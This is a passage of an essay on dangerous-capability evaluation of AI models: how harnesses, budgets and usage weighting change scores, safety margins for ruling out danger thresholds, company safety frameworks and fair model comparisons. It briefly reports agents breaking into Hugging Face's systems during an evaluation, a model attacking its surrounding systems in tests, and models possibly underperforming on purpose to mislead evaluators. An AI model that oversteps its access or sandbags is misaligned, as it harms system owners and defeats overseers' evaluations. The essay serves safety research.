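In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured rare harmful answers with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original model directly would need. They sampled from a deliberately less safe version of the model and corrected for how much more often that version gives harmful answers. The method requires access to the weights. They also found that ordinary rewording of a request could change the rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude. Testing one wording many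 times may therefore give a very poor estimate for other wordings, even if the estimate for that wording is precise.

### Too many cells and too little data about use

Just five harnesses, four effort levels, ten system prompts, three budgets and two safeguard settings make 1,200 combinations. An evaluator who only wants the mean doesn't need to test them all. They can sample runs at random in proportion to how often each combination is used, and the precision of the estimate then depends on the number of runs rather than the number of combinations.

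Sampling in proportion to use gives very little information about the rare configurations, which may be the most dangerous. Stratified sampling tests rare configurations more often than their share of use, then weights the results by that share. With 1,000 runs in proportion to use, configuration E gets ten runs, and its score has a standard error of about 16 points. If each of A to E gets 200 runs instead, the standard error for E falls to 3.5 points. The standard error of the weighted mean rises from 1.1 to 1.7 points, which seems a small loss of precision. Williams and colleagues suggest the same approach for finding rare failures in replayed conversations. Stratified sampling works only if the evaluator knows which configurations need extra runs.

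A more basic problem is that usage shares are private. Developers have logs that outsiders don't, and even a developer may not know what harness a customer has built around its API. Publishing the cells partly solves this, because readers can apply their own weights without the developer revealing anything about its customers. A company that splits its use of the invented model equally between C and D can calculate that its own mean is 39.5%, although the developer's overall mean is 16.9%.

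Errors in the shares also affect some summaries more than others. The scores of A to E range from 12% to 58%, so if the evaluator has assigned up to 5% of use to the wrong configurations, the mean can be off by at most 0.05 × 46, or 2.3 points. But the share of use above the threshold could be 6% instead of 1%. A developer with poor usage data can therefore still report a fairly accurate mean, but its estimate of the share of use above the threshold may be almost useless.

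Usage shares are weak evidence about adversaries. If one user in a million is planning an attack, that user's configuration has almost no weight in an average weighted by usage, and the attacker may choose a configuration that nobody else uses. Reweighting the cells can't correct for this, so claims about attackers still need a stated adversary and a search for the worst case.

Finally, the way people use a model changes after release. In OpenAI's data, the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues suspect that using only the most recent conversations would have improved their forecasts. Garcia-Lorite and Merino consider exhaustive testing before release impossible and recommend continued monitoring. If an existing configuration becomes more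 popular, as E does in the example, a developer can update the shares and recalculate every summary without running new tests. But a harness that didn't exist at the time of the evaluation has no results to reweight, so someone has to test it.

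## Which configuration should decide whether a model crosses a danger threshold?

A model needs stronger protections if the wrong person could get dangerous work out of it, even if almost nobody uses the configuration that makes this possible. The decision therefore depends on the model's highest score across R, the set of reachable configurations. Evaluators can test only a small part of R. That may be enough to show that the model has crossed the threshold, but showing that it hasn't is much harder.

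### One result can show danger, but not safety

Let t be the capability threshold. The model has crossed it if s(c) ≥ t for at least one configuration in R, so a single result can show that it has. The model is below the threshold only if s(c) < t for every configuration in R. A rule-out claim (that a model lacks a dangerous capability or stays below a threshold) therefore always rests partly on an argument about untested configurations.

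OpenAI's assessment of its model Astra, reported in *Path to Astra* (2026), is an example of the easier case. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for known flaws. OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built a new test from 20 flaws in V8, a browser component, that had been disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and turned an ordinary account on a hardened operating system into full control of the machine.

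OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the threshold. The published benchmark results came from Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defensive security work, not from the default production configuration. A low score in the consumer app would not have changed the conclusion, because Astra had already carried out the attacks.

Even a strong result needs checking. Astra's 100% would have been weak evidence on its own, since the answers might have been in its training data. A score just above the threshold may be luck, and a score from a configuration that the adversary can't reach doesn't count. Evaluators can investigate these doubts about a single result, but a rule-out claim raises doubts about every configuration in R.

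### How far below the threshold is far enough?

Others can check a rule-out claim more easily if the evaluators put a number on everything that could make their score too low. A simple version of the test is:

measured score + sampling error + elicitation gap + expected improvement < threshold

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured performance and what it would reach today with more or better elicitation. The expected improvement is what new methods will add before the next test.

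Suppose a model's best-found configuration solves 38 of 100 dangerous tasks on a separate test set, and the threshold is 50%. If the true success rate were exactly 50%, the standard error would be 5 points, and the score would come out more than 1.645 × 5, or 8.2, points too low only about 5% of the time. The evaluators think a better team could add 10 points now. They also expect new harnesses and techniques to add about 10 points a year, and they plan to test again in six months, so they allow another 5. The total is:

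38 + 8.2 + 10 + 5 = 61.2

This is above 50, so they can't rule out that the model is dangerous, although they haven't shown that it is. With these allowances, they could rule it out only if the measured score were below 26.8%.

Running more tasks wouldn't be enough. With 400 tasks, the sampling allowance would halve to 4.1 and the total would be 57.1. Even with no sampling error, the total would be 53, so the evaluators would have to reduce the other allowances too. If a second team worked hard to raise the model's score and barely improved it, the evaluators might justify an elicitation allowance of 4 points. Testing again after three months would cut the last allowance to 2.5. The total would then be 38 + 4.1 + 4 + 2.5, or 48.6, which is just low enough.

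If the developer publishes the weights, it can't recall the model after a later test, so the last allowance has to cover the whole period in which the model is useful to attackers. Three years of improvement at 10 points a year would raise the original total to 86.2.

The elicitation gap is the hardest term to estimate because past gaps have varied widely. METR's work on GPT-4 added 8 points, the best public harness for Claude 3.5 Sonnet added 29, and better elicitation raised one of Meta's cyber scores from 5% to 100%. An evaluator who measured that 5% and applied the original allowances would get 28.2% and wrongly conclude that the model was below the danger threshold. No reasonable margin can make up for elicitation that bad, so evaluators have to fix spurious failures before adding a margin.

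Anthropic's 2023 policy specified a numerical margin, a sixfold buffer in effective compute, a measure that combines the computation used in training with gains in efficiency. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped the buffer in 2024 because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large it should be. This is a good reason not to treat 61.2 as a precise estimate. But evaluators who compare 38 directly with 50 also rely on a number, because they assume that the three allowances total less than 12 points. Writing the allowances down lets other people dispute them.

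### How likely does the danger have to be?

How cautious to be depends on the costs of two possible mistakes. A miss leaves a dangerous model without the protections it needs. A false alarm puts those protections on a model that doesn't need them. Let p be the probability that the model crosses the threshold in some reachable configuration. Let M be how much worse a miss is than having added the protections, and let F be the cost of a false alarm. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M, and acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. The developer should therefore act when:

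p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability that the model crosses the danger threshold exceeds 1 in 21, or about 4.8%.

Suppose the evaluators' best estimate of the worst-case score before the next test is 45%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. If the uncertainty is roughly normal, there is about a 20% chance that the true score is at or above the 50% threshold. The developer should add the protections even though the model is probably below the threshold. It could reasonably omit them only if the best estimate were about 40% or lower.

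The ratio of 20 is invented, but a developer can estimate its own. If releasing a dangerous model without protections had a 10% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, the expected loss would be $20 billion. If unnecessary protections cost $1 billion, the ratio would be roughly 20. Protections that prevented only half the harm would halve the ratio, and the developer should then act once p reaches 1 in 11. These estimates will be rough, but p doesn't have to be precise when it is far from the cut-off.

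OpenAI took precautions with Astra before it was sure that the model had crossed the Critical threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical ability. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Twenty-five days later, it decided that Astra had crossed the threshold.

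OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the precautions slowed development. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models meant for release, and held back its largest planned training run. It estimated that monitoring required roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored. OpenAI was also responding to a separate incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, so the threshold decision accounts for only part of the delay and added computation.

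### What companies and regulators require

Of the large developers' policies, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to specifying a configuration. OpenAI aims to measure what the adversary in its threat model could get from a model, so it uses the highest-capability settings, the best available harnesses, and a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If it plans to release the weights, it may also fine-tune the model. It treats the result as a lower bound because elicitation keeps improving.

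This rules out relying on the default, but it doesn't settle how large the margin should be. OpenAI promises to account for the uncertainty but doesn't commit to an amount. The AI Lab Watch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the whole point of these tests is to put an upper bound on capabilities. The objection is right about claims that a model is safe, since those need some allowance for what the tests missed. A lower bound is enough only to show that a model has crossed a threshold.

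OpenAI also recognises that a rule-out claim can stop applying even if the model hasn't changed. It commits to a new assessment if it allows fine-tuning, releases the weights or adds significant features that make the old assessment inapplicable. Such changes add configurations to R that the earlier claim didn't cover.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but in September it still judged Astra by the 2025 definitions. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

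Anthropic has moved further from fixed tests. Version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, sets no standard for elicitation. It recommends that developers make a "strong argument" about each risk, for example that small groups won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights. Anthropic thinks it is too early to specify which evaluations should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report that covers its evidence and whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds.

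The earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had a clearer rule, which rightly put the burden of proof on Anthropic. Unless Anthropic could show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. Under the 2026 policy, the question matters less for one risk, because Anthropic commits to keeping its existing protections against help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A developer that has already adopted these protections gains little from arguing that a model doesn't need them.

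Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, uses capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. When Google introduced the framework, Google DeepMind (2024) described "early warning evaluations" that alert the company when a model is approaching one of these levels. These evaluations must run often enough to give the alert before the model reaches the level. Setting the alert below the threshold is another way to add a safety margin. In the example above, an alert at 26.8% would have the same effect as adding 23.2 points to the score.

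In April 2026, Google added another set of levels to track in some fields (Google DeepMind, 2025, updated announcement). An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version an improvement but finds that it still depends on internal judgement with little external accountability.

These documents began as voluntary policies, but some laws now refer to them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, explain that the EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing the EU's code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for risk management. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks. The law allows fines of up to $1 million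 for each violation of a developer's own framework, but it is unclear what would count as a violation. A developer that commits to "appropriate" elicitation is therefore harder to hold to account than one that names a harness, a budget and a margin.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the EU code and the California law, but kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation.

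Stelling and colleagues think thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. They scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from other high-risk industries. The median framework scored 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, scored 34%. Even a framework combining the best practice of all twelve would have scored only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation. The scores measure the written frameworks, so a company's actual testing could be better or worse than its score suggests. Several companies have since revised their frameworks.

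### Do companies' tests support their rule-out claims?

Stein-Perlman argued in 2025 that AI companies' evaluation reports mostly don't support their safety claims. He criticized poor elicitation, but his main complaint was that companies seldom explained why their results indicated safety or which results would have changed their minds.

OpenAI's o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests and did well on the fourth. OpenAI said its models were close to its High threshold for biology but didn't explain why o3 was still below it. Google cited the results of six multiple-choice tests as evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in this area, but didn't compare them with human scores. OpenAI cited its models' limited success on professional-level security challenges, but one of its systems had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI hadn't said what score would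 be too high. Google also kept its verdict on AI research after the nearly fivefold correction to Gemini's score. It may have had good reasons, but outsiders can't judge them without knowing the cut-off.

Meta was right that its model lacked dangerous cyber abilities, and Stein-Perlman doesn't claim otherwise. But Meta's tests gave no good reason to draw that conclusion. A company that reasons this way will reach the wrong conclusion once it builds a dangerous model.

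Anthropic had already raised some of this criticism itself in 2024, when it reviewed its first year under its policy in a post on its updates page (Anthropic, 2026). The company admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or letting the model reason step by step. It thought these gaps were unlikely to have hidden much ability, and began tracking them.

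Since then, OpenAI has stopped making some of the claims that Stein-Perlman questioned. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family, including the cheapest, as High in both biology and cybersecurity, and claims only that none reaches High in AI self-improvement. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case about such risks, so it met part of the requirements without conceding that the model had crossed the threshold.

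These changes may not be responses to Stein-Perlman. Elicitation still matters because a developer that treats a model as High must also decide whether it is Critical, and weak tests can lead to the wrong decision there too.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes legally requiring developers to list the assumptions behind their evaluations and defend them, with outside experts reviewing the defence. One assumption is that the developer has considered all the relevant ways the model could cause harm. Another is that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real danger. This second assumption is demanding, because a model might reach the same harmful result by a route the tasks don't cover. The developer would also have to argue that its elicitation was adequate.

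Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to defend their elicitation when the risk is human misuse, because evaluators can play the role of attackers and be given advantages such as fine-tuning and a model without safety training.

For harm that a model might cause on its own, however, evaluators need to get close to the true limit of what the model can do, instead of using human attackers as the comparison. They could fall short because the model might be able to use methods they don't know about or might underperform on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart don't see how anyone can currently justify assuming that evaluators have reached this limit.

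They propose that regulators stop development if the developer can't justify its assumptions. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability. Since they believe that many of these assumptions can't be justified today, this could stop a great deal of development immediately. Readers who think missing a dangerous capability would be catastrophic may accept that, while others will find it far too restrictive. But requiring developers to declare and defend their assumptions is useful even without the automatic halt. In the example above, the developer would have to explain why it chose an elicitation allowance of 10 points and not 30.

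### Testing in stages

Requiring the strongest possible elicitation for every model would lead to some unnecessary safeguards. A team with months of time and millions of dollars might produce a score that no realistic attacker could reach, and the developer would then pay for protections against an unrealistic risk. Those protections would also hinder users. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including work by people defending their own systems.

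Much weaker tests are also enough for many models. Evaluators don't need a custom harness and a large budget to establish that a small, old chatbot can't attack a corporate network. Testing too often can lower the quality of each test. Anthropic extended the interval between its full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent testing over better methods.

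A staged procedure deals with both problems by putting more effort into elicitation only while the answer is in doubt. The evaluators first name the adversary and set the allowances. They then start with tests that take little effort and a large allowance for elicitation, which they reduce only as their own work justifies it. The table shows how this could work with a threshold of 50%. The last column gives the highest score that would support a rule-out claim.

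| Stage | What the evaluators do | Sampling + elicitation + improvement | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run 100 tasks in a standard agent harness with high effort and refusals removed | 8.2 + 30 + 5 | 6.8% |
| 2 | Search for the best configuration within the adversary's budget, then run 100 new tasks | 8.2 + 10 + 5 | 26.8% |
| 3 | Bring in experts and a second team, run 400 new tasks and plan to retest in three months | 4.1 + 4 + 2.5 | 39.4% |

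The first stage's 30-point allowance is close to the gap between the simple harness and the best public one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a model scores 4%, evaluators could stop testing after that stage, provided they have read its failed attempts and found no spurious failures. Without that check, evaluators following this procedure would have cleared a model on the basis of Meta's 5% score.

Testing could also stop after the first stage for a model that scores 63% in a configuration the adversary can reach, because that score is above the threshold by more than the sampling error. Further elicitation might raise the score but wouldn't change the decision. Most of the work therefore goes to models like the one that scored 38%. That model passes the third stage only if its score stays below 39.4% after the experts and the second team have tried to raise it. If they raise it to 45%, the developer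 should treat the model as having crossed the threshold, because the developer can no longer make a good case that the model hasn't.

The highest credible score from any stage has to count in later stages. Otherwise, a developer could repeat the test until it got a low score by chance.

OpenAI already tests in stages. It runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, and sets "indicative thresholds" for them in advance. An internal safety group can then request "deep dives", such as testing by experts, outside evaluations or laboratory studies. If the automated results stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model has not reached the danger threshold. That conclusion is sound only if the indicative thresholds are low enough to allow for everything the automated tests miss.

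Anthropic's 2025 policy used a different first stage, which compared each new model with the last one to receive a comprehensive assessment. The new model also needed a comprehensive assessment if effective compute in the relevant fields had grown at least fourfold, or if six months of elicitation improvements had accumulated. This prevented a company from avoiding testing through a series of small upgrades, which would have been possible if each model were compared only with the previous release.

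The allowance for future improvement also depends on the company keeping to its evaluation schedule. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of twelve company policies, lists commitments on how often to run evaluations in nine of them. A company without such a commitment can't justify allowing for only three months of improvement.

Testing in stages takes time, and a dangerous model could do harm before the last stage ends. OpenAI therefore starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before making a formal decision. The cost rule also implies that a developer should restrict access during testing if the interim probability of danger is above the cut-off. The developer then has more reason to test thoroughly, because a result that convincingly rules out danger would let it lift the restrictions.

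### What the default can still decide

The default result can't support a rule-out claim because it covers only one configuration. An average over real use can't either, since it would fall if the number of ordinary users doubled, even though an attacker could do as much as before. In the first section's example, the default result and the average were both below 17%, although customers could reach 58%. Averages over a few benchmarks and harnesses may also be unreliable, as Gringras's estimate of 0.251 for a combined safety score suggests. If the model exceeds the threshold in its default configuration, however, the evaluators don't need to test anything else.

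The default configuration matters most after the developer has accepted that a model is dangerous, because whether its safeguards are good enough depends on the products people can use. For Astra, OpenAI measured hacking ability with special access and tested the safeguards separately. On a set of attempts to get around cyber restrictions, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, so other safeguards would have to stop the remaining 8.5% for Astra.

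Each product needs its own test because the same safeguard can work differently in each one. If OpenAI's monitor flags a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. Customers with Daybreak Blue access can use abilities that others can't, so a good result for the default product doesn't show that their access is safe.

Testing the default configuration also reveals little about risks during development, when OpenAI already requires safeguards for models that reach its Critical threshold. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards on very hard hacking tasks. In 56% of the tests, the model tried to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task, which Astra never did. OpenAI believes the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but the agents responsible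 were running in an internal evaluation.

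## Which configuration makes a comparison between models fair?

A danger threshold applies to one model at a time, but people also use evaluations to compare models, for example to choose the safer of two products or to see how much more capable a new model is than its predecessor. The difference between two scores can come from the models or from the configurations in which evaluators tested them.

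A fair comparison can mean two things. Evaluators can give every model the same harness and budget, so that only the model differs, or they can test each model with the set-up in which it performs best, so that a harness that suits one model doesn't put the others at a disadvantage. OpenAI calls a test under shared conditions a controlled comparison. If evaluators optimise a separate set-up for each model, OpenAI wants them to label the result as a comparison of systems.

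### When the harness changes the winner

Suppose evaluators test two invented models, X and Y, in two harnesses.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Each at its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 52% | 44% | 52% |
| Model Y | 46% | 55% | 55% |
| Leader | X by 6 points | Y by 11 points | Y by 3 points |

None of these results is wrong. A company that can only use harness 1 should choose X. Someone who wants to know which model a skilled user could get more from should look at Y's 3-point lead.

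The winner changes because moving from harness 1 to harness 2 costs X 8 points and gains Y 9. Statisticians call this an interaction, which means that the effect of the harness depends on the model. Its size is the difference between the two changes:

[B(Y, H₂) − B(Y, H₁)] − [B(X, H₂) − B(X, H₁)] = 9 − (−8) = 17

If the interaction between model and harness were zero, X would lead by 6 points in both harnesses, and evaluators could use either one. With an interaction of 17 points, X leads by 6 points in one harness and trails by 11 in the other. Behaviour tests have the same problem. Gringras's map-reduce harness made Opus more sycophantic and Llama 4 less so.

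Interactions are hard to measure because all four scores contribute error. With 100 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 5 points. If the errors are independent, the interaction has a standard error of about 10, so even a 17-point interaction could be due to chance. With 400 tasks, the interaction's standard error falls to 5, and a 17-point interaction is unlikely to be chance. Many published reversals are based on far fewer tasks. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 in one harness and scored lower in another. But rerunning one model in the same harness moved its score from 73.3% to 86.7%, about as much as changing the harness did.

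### Three harnesses and three winners on GAIA

Starace's GAIA study is large enough to show real interactions between model and harness. Five models made three attempts at each of 139 questions in three harnesses. The first harness is ReAct, the evaluation software's default. The second splits the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that checks the answer. In the third, the model writes a complete plan without using tools and then carries it out. The table shows the share of completed runs on the harder questions that gave the right answer.

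| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5% | 52.9% | 25.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 75.5% | 72.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56.0% | 84.9% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

GPT-5.5 leads in ReAct, Opus leads with the planner, actor and rater, and Gemini leads when the model plans first. The top three are within 4 points in the last column, too close to rank with 86 questions. But Opus trails GPT-5.5 by 20 points in ReAct and does not trail it in the other two harnesses. Starace found in a statistical test that the harnesses affected some models more than others, and that chance alone would produce such differences less than 1 time in 10,000.

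Starace predicted that better models would depend less on their harness. This held only on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points.

Like the 28-point gap, Opus's win depends on leaving out unfinished runs. Of 6,255 planned runs, 348 never finished, all of them with Anthropic's models. Counting these as failures cuts Opus's score with the planner, actor and rater to 69.8%, and GPT-5.5 then leads in that configuration too. Neither way of counting is fair to every model, because leaving the runs out may remove harder questions, while counting them as failures penalises Opus for a software fault.

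ReAct's different tools can't explain the whole interaction. The other two harnesses used the same tools, and switching between them still lowered Haiku's score by 27.5 points and raised Gemini's by 10.8. But the results might change with reasoning turned on, because a model that reasons at length may plan without being told to, and a planning harness would then help it less.

### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

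METR found much smaller effects when it tested the agent products that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. It compares models by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR mostly uses ReAct and a harness called Triframe. In Triframe, before each action, an advisor suggests a strategy, several copies of the model propose actions, and other copies rate them. Sceptics suspected that Claude Code and Codex would do better, since Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised them for their own models.

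In February 2026, METR reported time horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and for GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Claude Code might have needed more tokens than ReAct, so METR raised Claude Code's limit from 8 million to 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed.

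These results don't show that the harnesses are equally good, because METR's time horizons are imprecise and a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed. METR also ran Codex with GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI had trained specifically for Codex. It also tested the products outside their normal use, and at the end of many Codex runs GPT-5 offered further help although no user was present.

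Preliminary runs suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 did better in Triframe. If so, using a single harness for both would have put one of them at a disadvantage. To avoid this, METR picks a harness for each model on a small development set, then runs the model six times on every task in a larger test set, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. Its published comparisons are therefore closer to testing each model at its best, given a short list of harnesses, than to testing all models in the same harness.

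### Why CORE-Bench gave a different answer

Opus 4.5 scored much higher on CORE-Bench with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's (HAL) own harness for the benchmark. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, and HAL tests many models in standard harnesses. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports both scores.

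| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

On CORE-Bench Hard, the older Opus 4.1 beats Opus 4.5 by 9 points when both run in CORE-Agent, but Opus 4.5 wins by 36 points when both run in Claude Code. The benchmark has only 45 tasks, and HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard lists a single run for nearly every entry, so the 9-point lead, a difference of four tasks, could be luck. The 36-point lead is a difference of 16 tasks and is less likely to be luck. Opus 4.5's run also cost less in Claude Code ($87) than in CORE-Agent ($169), according to HAL's pages for *Claude Code* and *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*.

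HAL later corrected grading errors by hand, which raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code to 95%. Comparing that score with the others in the table would be unfair because HAL had not regraded them.

HAL suggests two explanations for the jump. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and held back stronger ones. METR's test counts somewhat against the tuning explanation, because a model tuned for Claude Code should have done better with it than with ReAct there too, unless the tuning helps only with certain kinds of task. The results more likely differ because METR compared Claude Code with a harness that already suited Opus 4.5, while HAL compared it with one it had built to run every model.

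The same reasoning applies to GAIA, where the default harness worked poorly with Opus. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a simple loop with a command line may be enough. A harness that adds 36 points on one benchmark may therefore add nothing on another.

### Can rankings survive when scores don't?

If a weaker harness cuts three models' scores from 80%, 60% and 40% to 60%, 45% and 30%, the models' ranking stays the same. Some evaluators therefore hope that rankings are reliable even where scores aren't.

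*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) offers some support. The study covers eight benchmarks, 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations. Ndzomga chose a subset of each benchmark's tasks using results from every harness but one, then used that subset to predict the full results of agents in the harness left out. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.92, and about 90% of pairs of agents were in the right order. But the predictions explained only 65% of the variation in scores, down from 90% when the data included other agents in the same harness.

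However, this doesn't test whether models keep their order when the harness changes, because Ndzomga compared the subset with the full benchmark in the same new harness. A good subset would recover the models' order in that harness even if it were completely different from their order in the old ones.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated how well two harnesses agree on the ranking of models that attempt the same tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement ranged from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench. Ndzomga's correlation on Online Mind2Web was above 0.90, so a subset of tasks can predict a ranking very well even if another harness would produce a different one. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who also used HAL's data, found that rankings stayed largely the same when the harness changed on SciCode, a scientific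 programming benchmark, but changed substantially on most of the other benchmarks.

CORE-Bench has the highest agreement even though Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 swapped places on it. Scores on its leaderboard run from about 4% to 78%, and almost any harness can separate models that far apart. High agreement across all the models is therefore weak evidence about the order of two strong ones, which is usually what people want to know. Hardy and colleagues' estimates are also uncertain, because most of these benchmarks had only two or three harnesses. The 95% interval for Online Mind2Web, for example, runs from nearly 0 to 0.58.

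Adding tasks doesn't solve the problem, as the reliability formula that Gringras used for a combined safety score shows. With unlimited tasks and h harnesses, the error that remains is V(interaction) / h, where V(interaction) is the variance of the gains and losses that particular harnesses cause for particular models. The reliability of a ranking of models then can't exceed:

V(models) / [V(models) + V(interaction) / h]

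If the two variances are equal, the limit on reliability is 0.5 with one harness, 0.67 with two and 0.8 with four. Hardy and colleagues estimated that adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of existing model rankings by at most about 0.10. On Online Mind2Web, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. An evaluator who can do more runs should usually use them to test another harness.

The same data rank combinations of model and harness with high reliability (0.94 or higher on every HAL benchmark). A leaderboard can therefore correctly rank Opus 4.5 in Claude Code above Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent while providing little evidence about which model is better in general.

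### Equal tokens, money, time or attempts

Evaluators who want to give models equal budgets have to decide whether to equalize tokens, money or time. Suppose an expensive model succeeds in 40% of attempts, and each attempt uses 1 million tokens, costs $5 and takes two hours. A cheap model succeeds in 15%, and each attempt uses 2 million tokens, costs $1 and takes half an hour. The table gives each model's chance of at least one success if attempts are independent and run one after another.

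| Held equal | Expensive model | Cheap model |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40% | 15% |
| 2 million tokens | 64% | 15% |
| $5 | 40% | 56% |
| Two hours | 40% | 48% |

The expensive model scores higher when both models get the same number of attempts or tokens, and the cheap one scores higher when both get the same amount of money or time. Equal attempts favour a model that does a lot of work in each attempt. Equal tokens favour a concise model, regardless of its price per token. Equal money favours a cheap model, and equal time favours a fast one, provided the user can recognise a success among several failures.

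A model with a lower price per token can cost more per correct answer. In Starace's ReAct runs on the easier questions, Sonnet cost $0.44 per correct answer and Opus cost $0.24. Opus is more expensive per token, but Sonnet used more tokens and got fewer answers right.

Harnesses also use up budgets at very different rates. Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks. Tokens per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40, while each model's success rate differed by at most 8 points between harnesses. A tight token limit could therefore determine which model scores higher by cutting off the one in the less efficient harness. In HAL's data, Gundlach and colleagues found cases where a different harness reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost.

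Equal effort labels don't make budgets equal either. On HAL's leaderboard, "high" reasoning means 4,096 tokens for other companies' reasoning models, while OpenAI's models use their own effort settings. Companies that test coding models in their makers' own products face the same problem. On a coding benchmark from Snorkel AI, a company that publishes AI leaderboards, GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort tied at 14.29% on the strictest measure. Those scores don't show that Sol cost $3.84 for each stage of a problem while Opus cost $0.99.

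When comparing models on a dangerous capability, evaluators should give each model the same amount of whatever resource limits the adversary, such as money or time. A criminal with little money may be able to wait weeks, while someone attacking a live network may have plenty of money but only a few hours before the defenders respond. Evaluators can also give every model enough budget for its score to stop rising. METR checked for this with Claude Code's larger token limit. Once both models' scores have stopped rising, small differences in budget no longer matter, although differences in cost still do.

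### Comparing models over time

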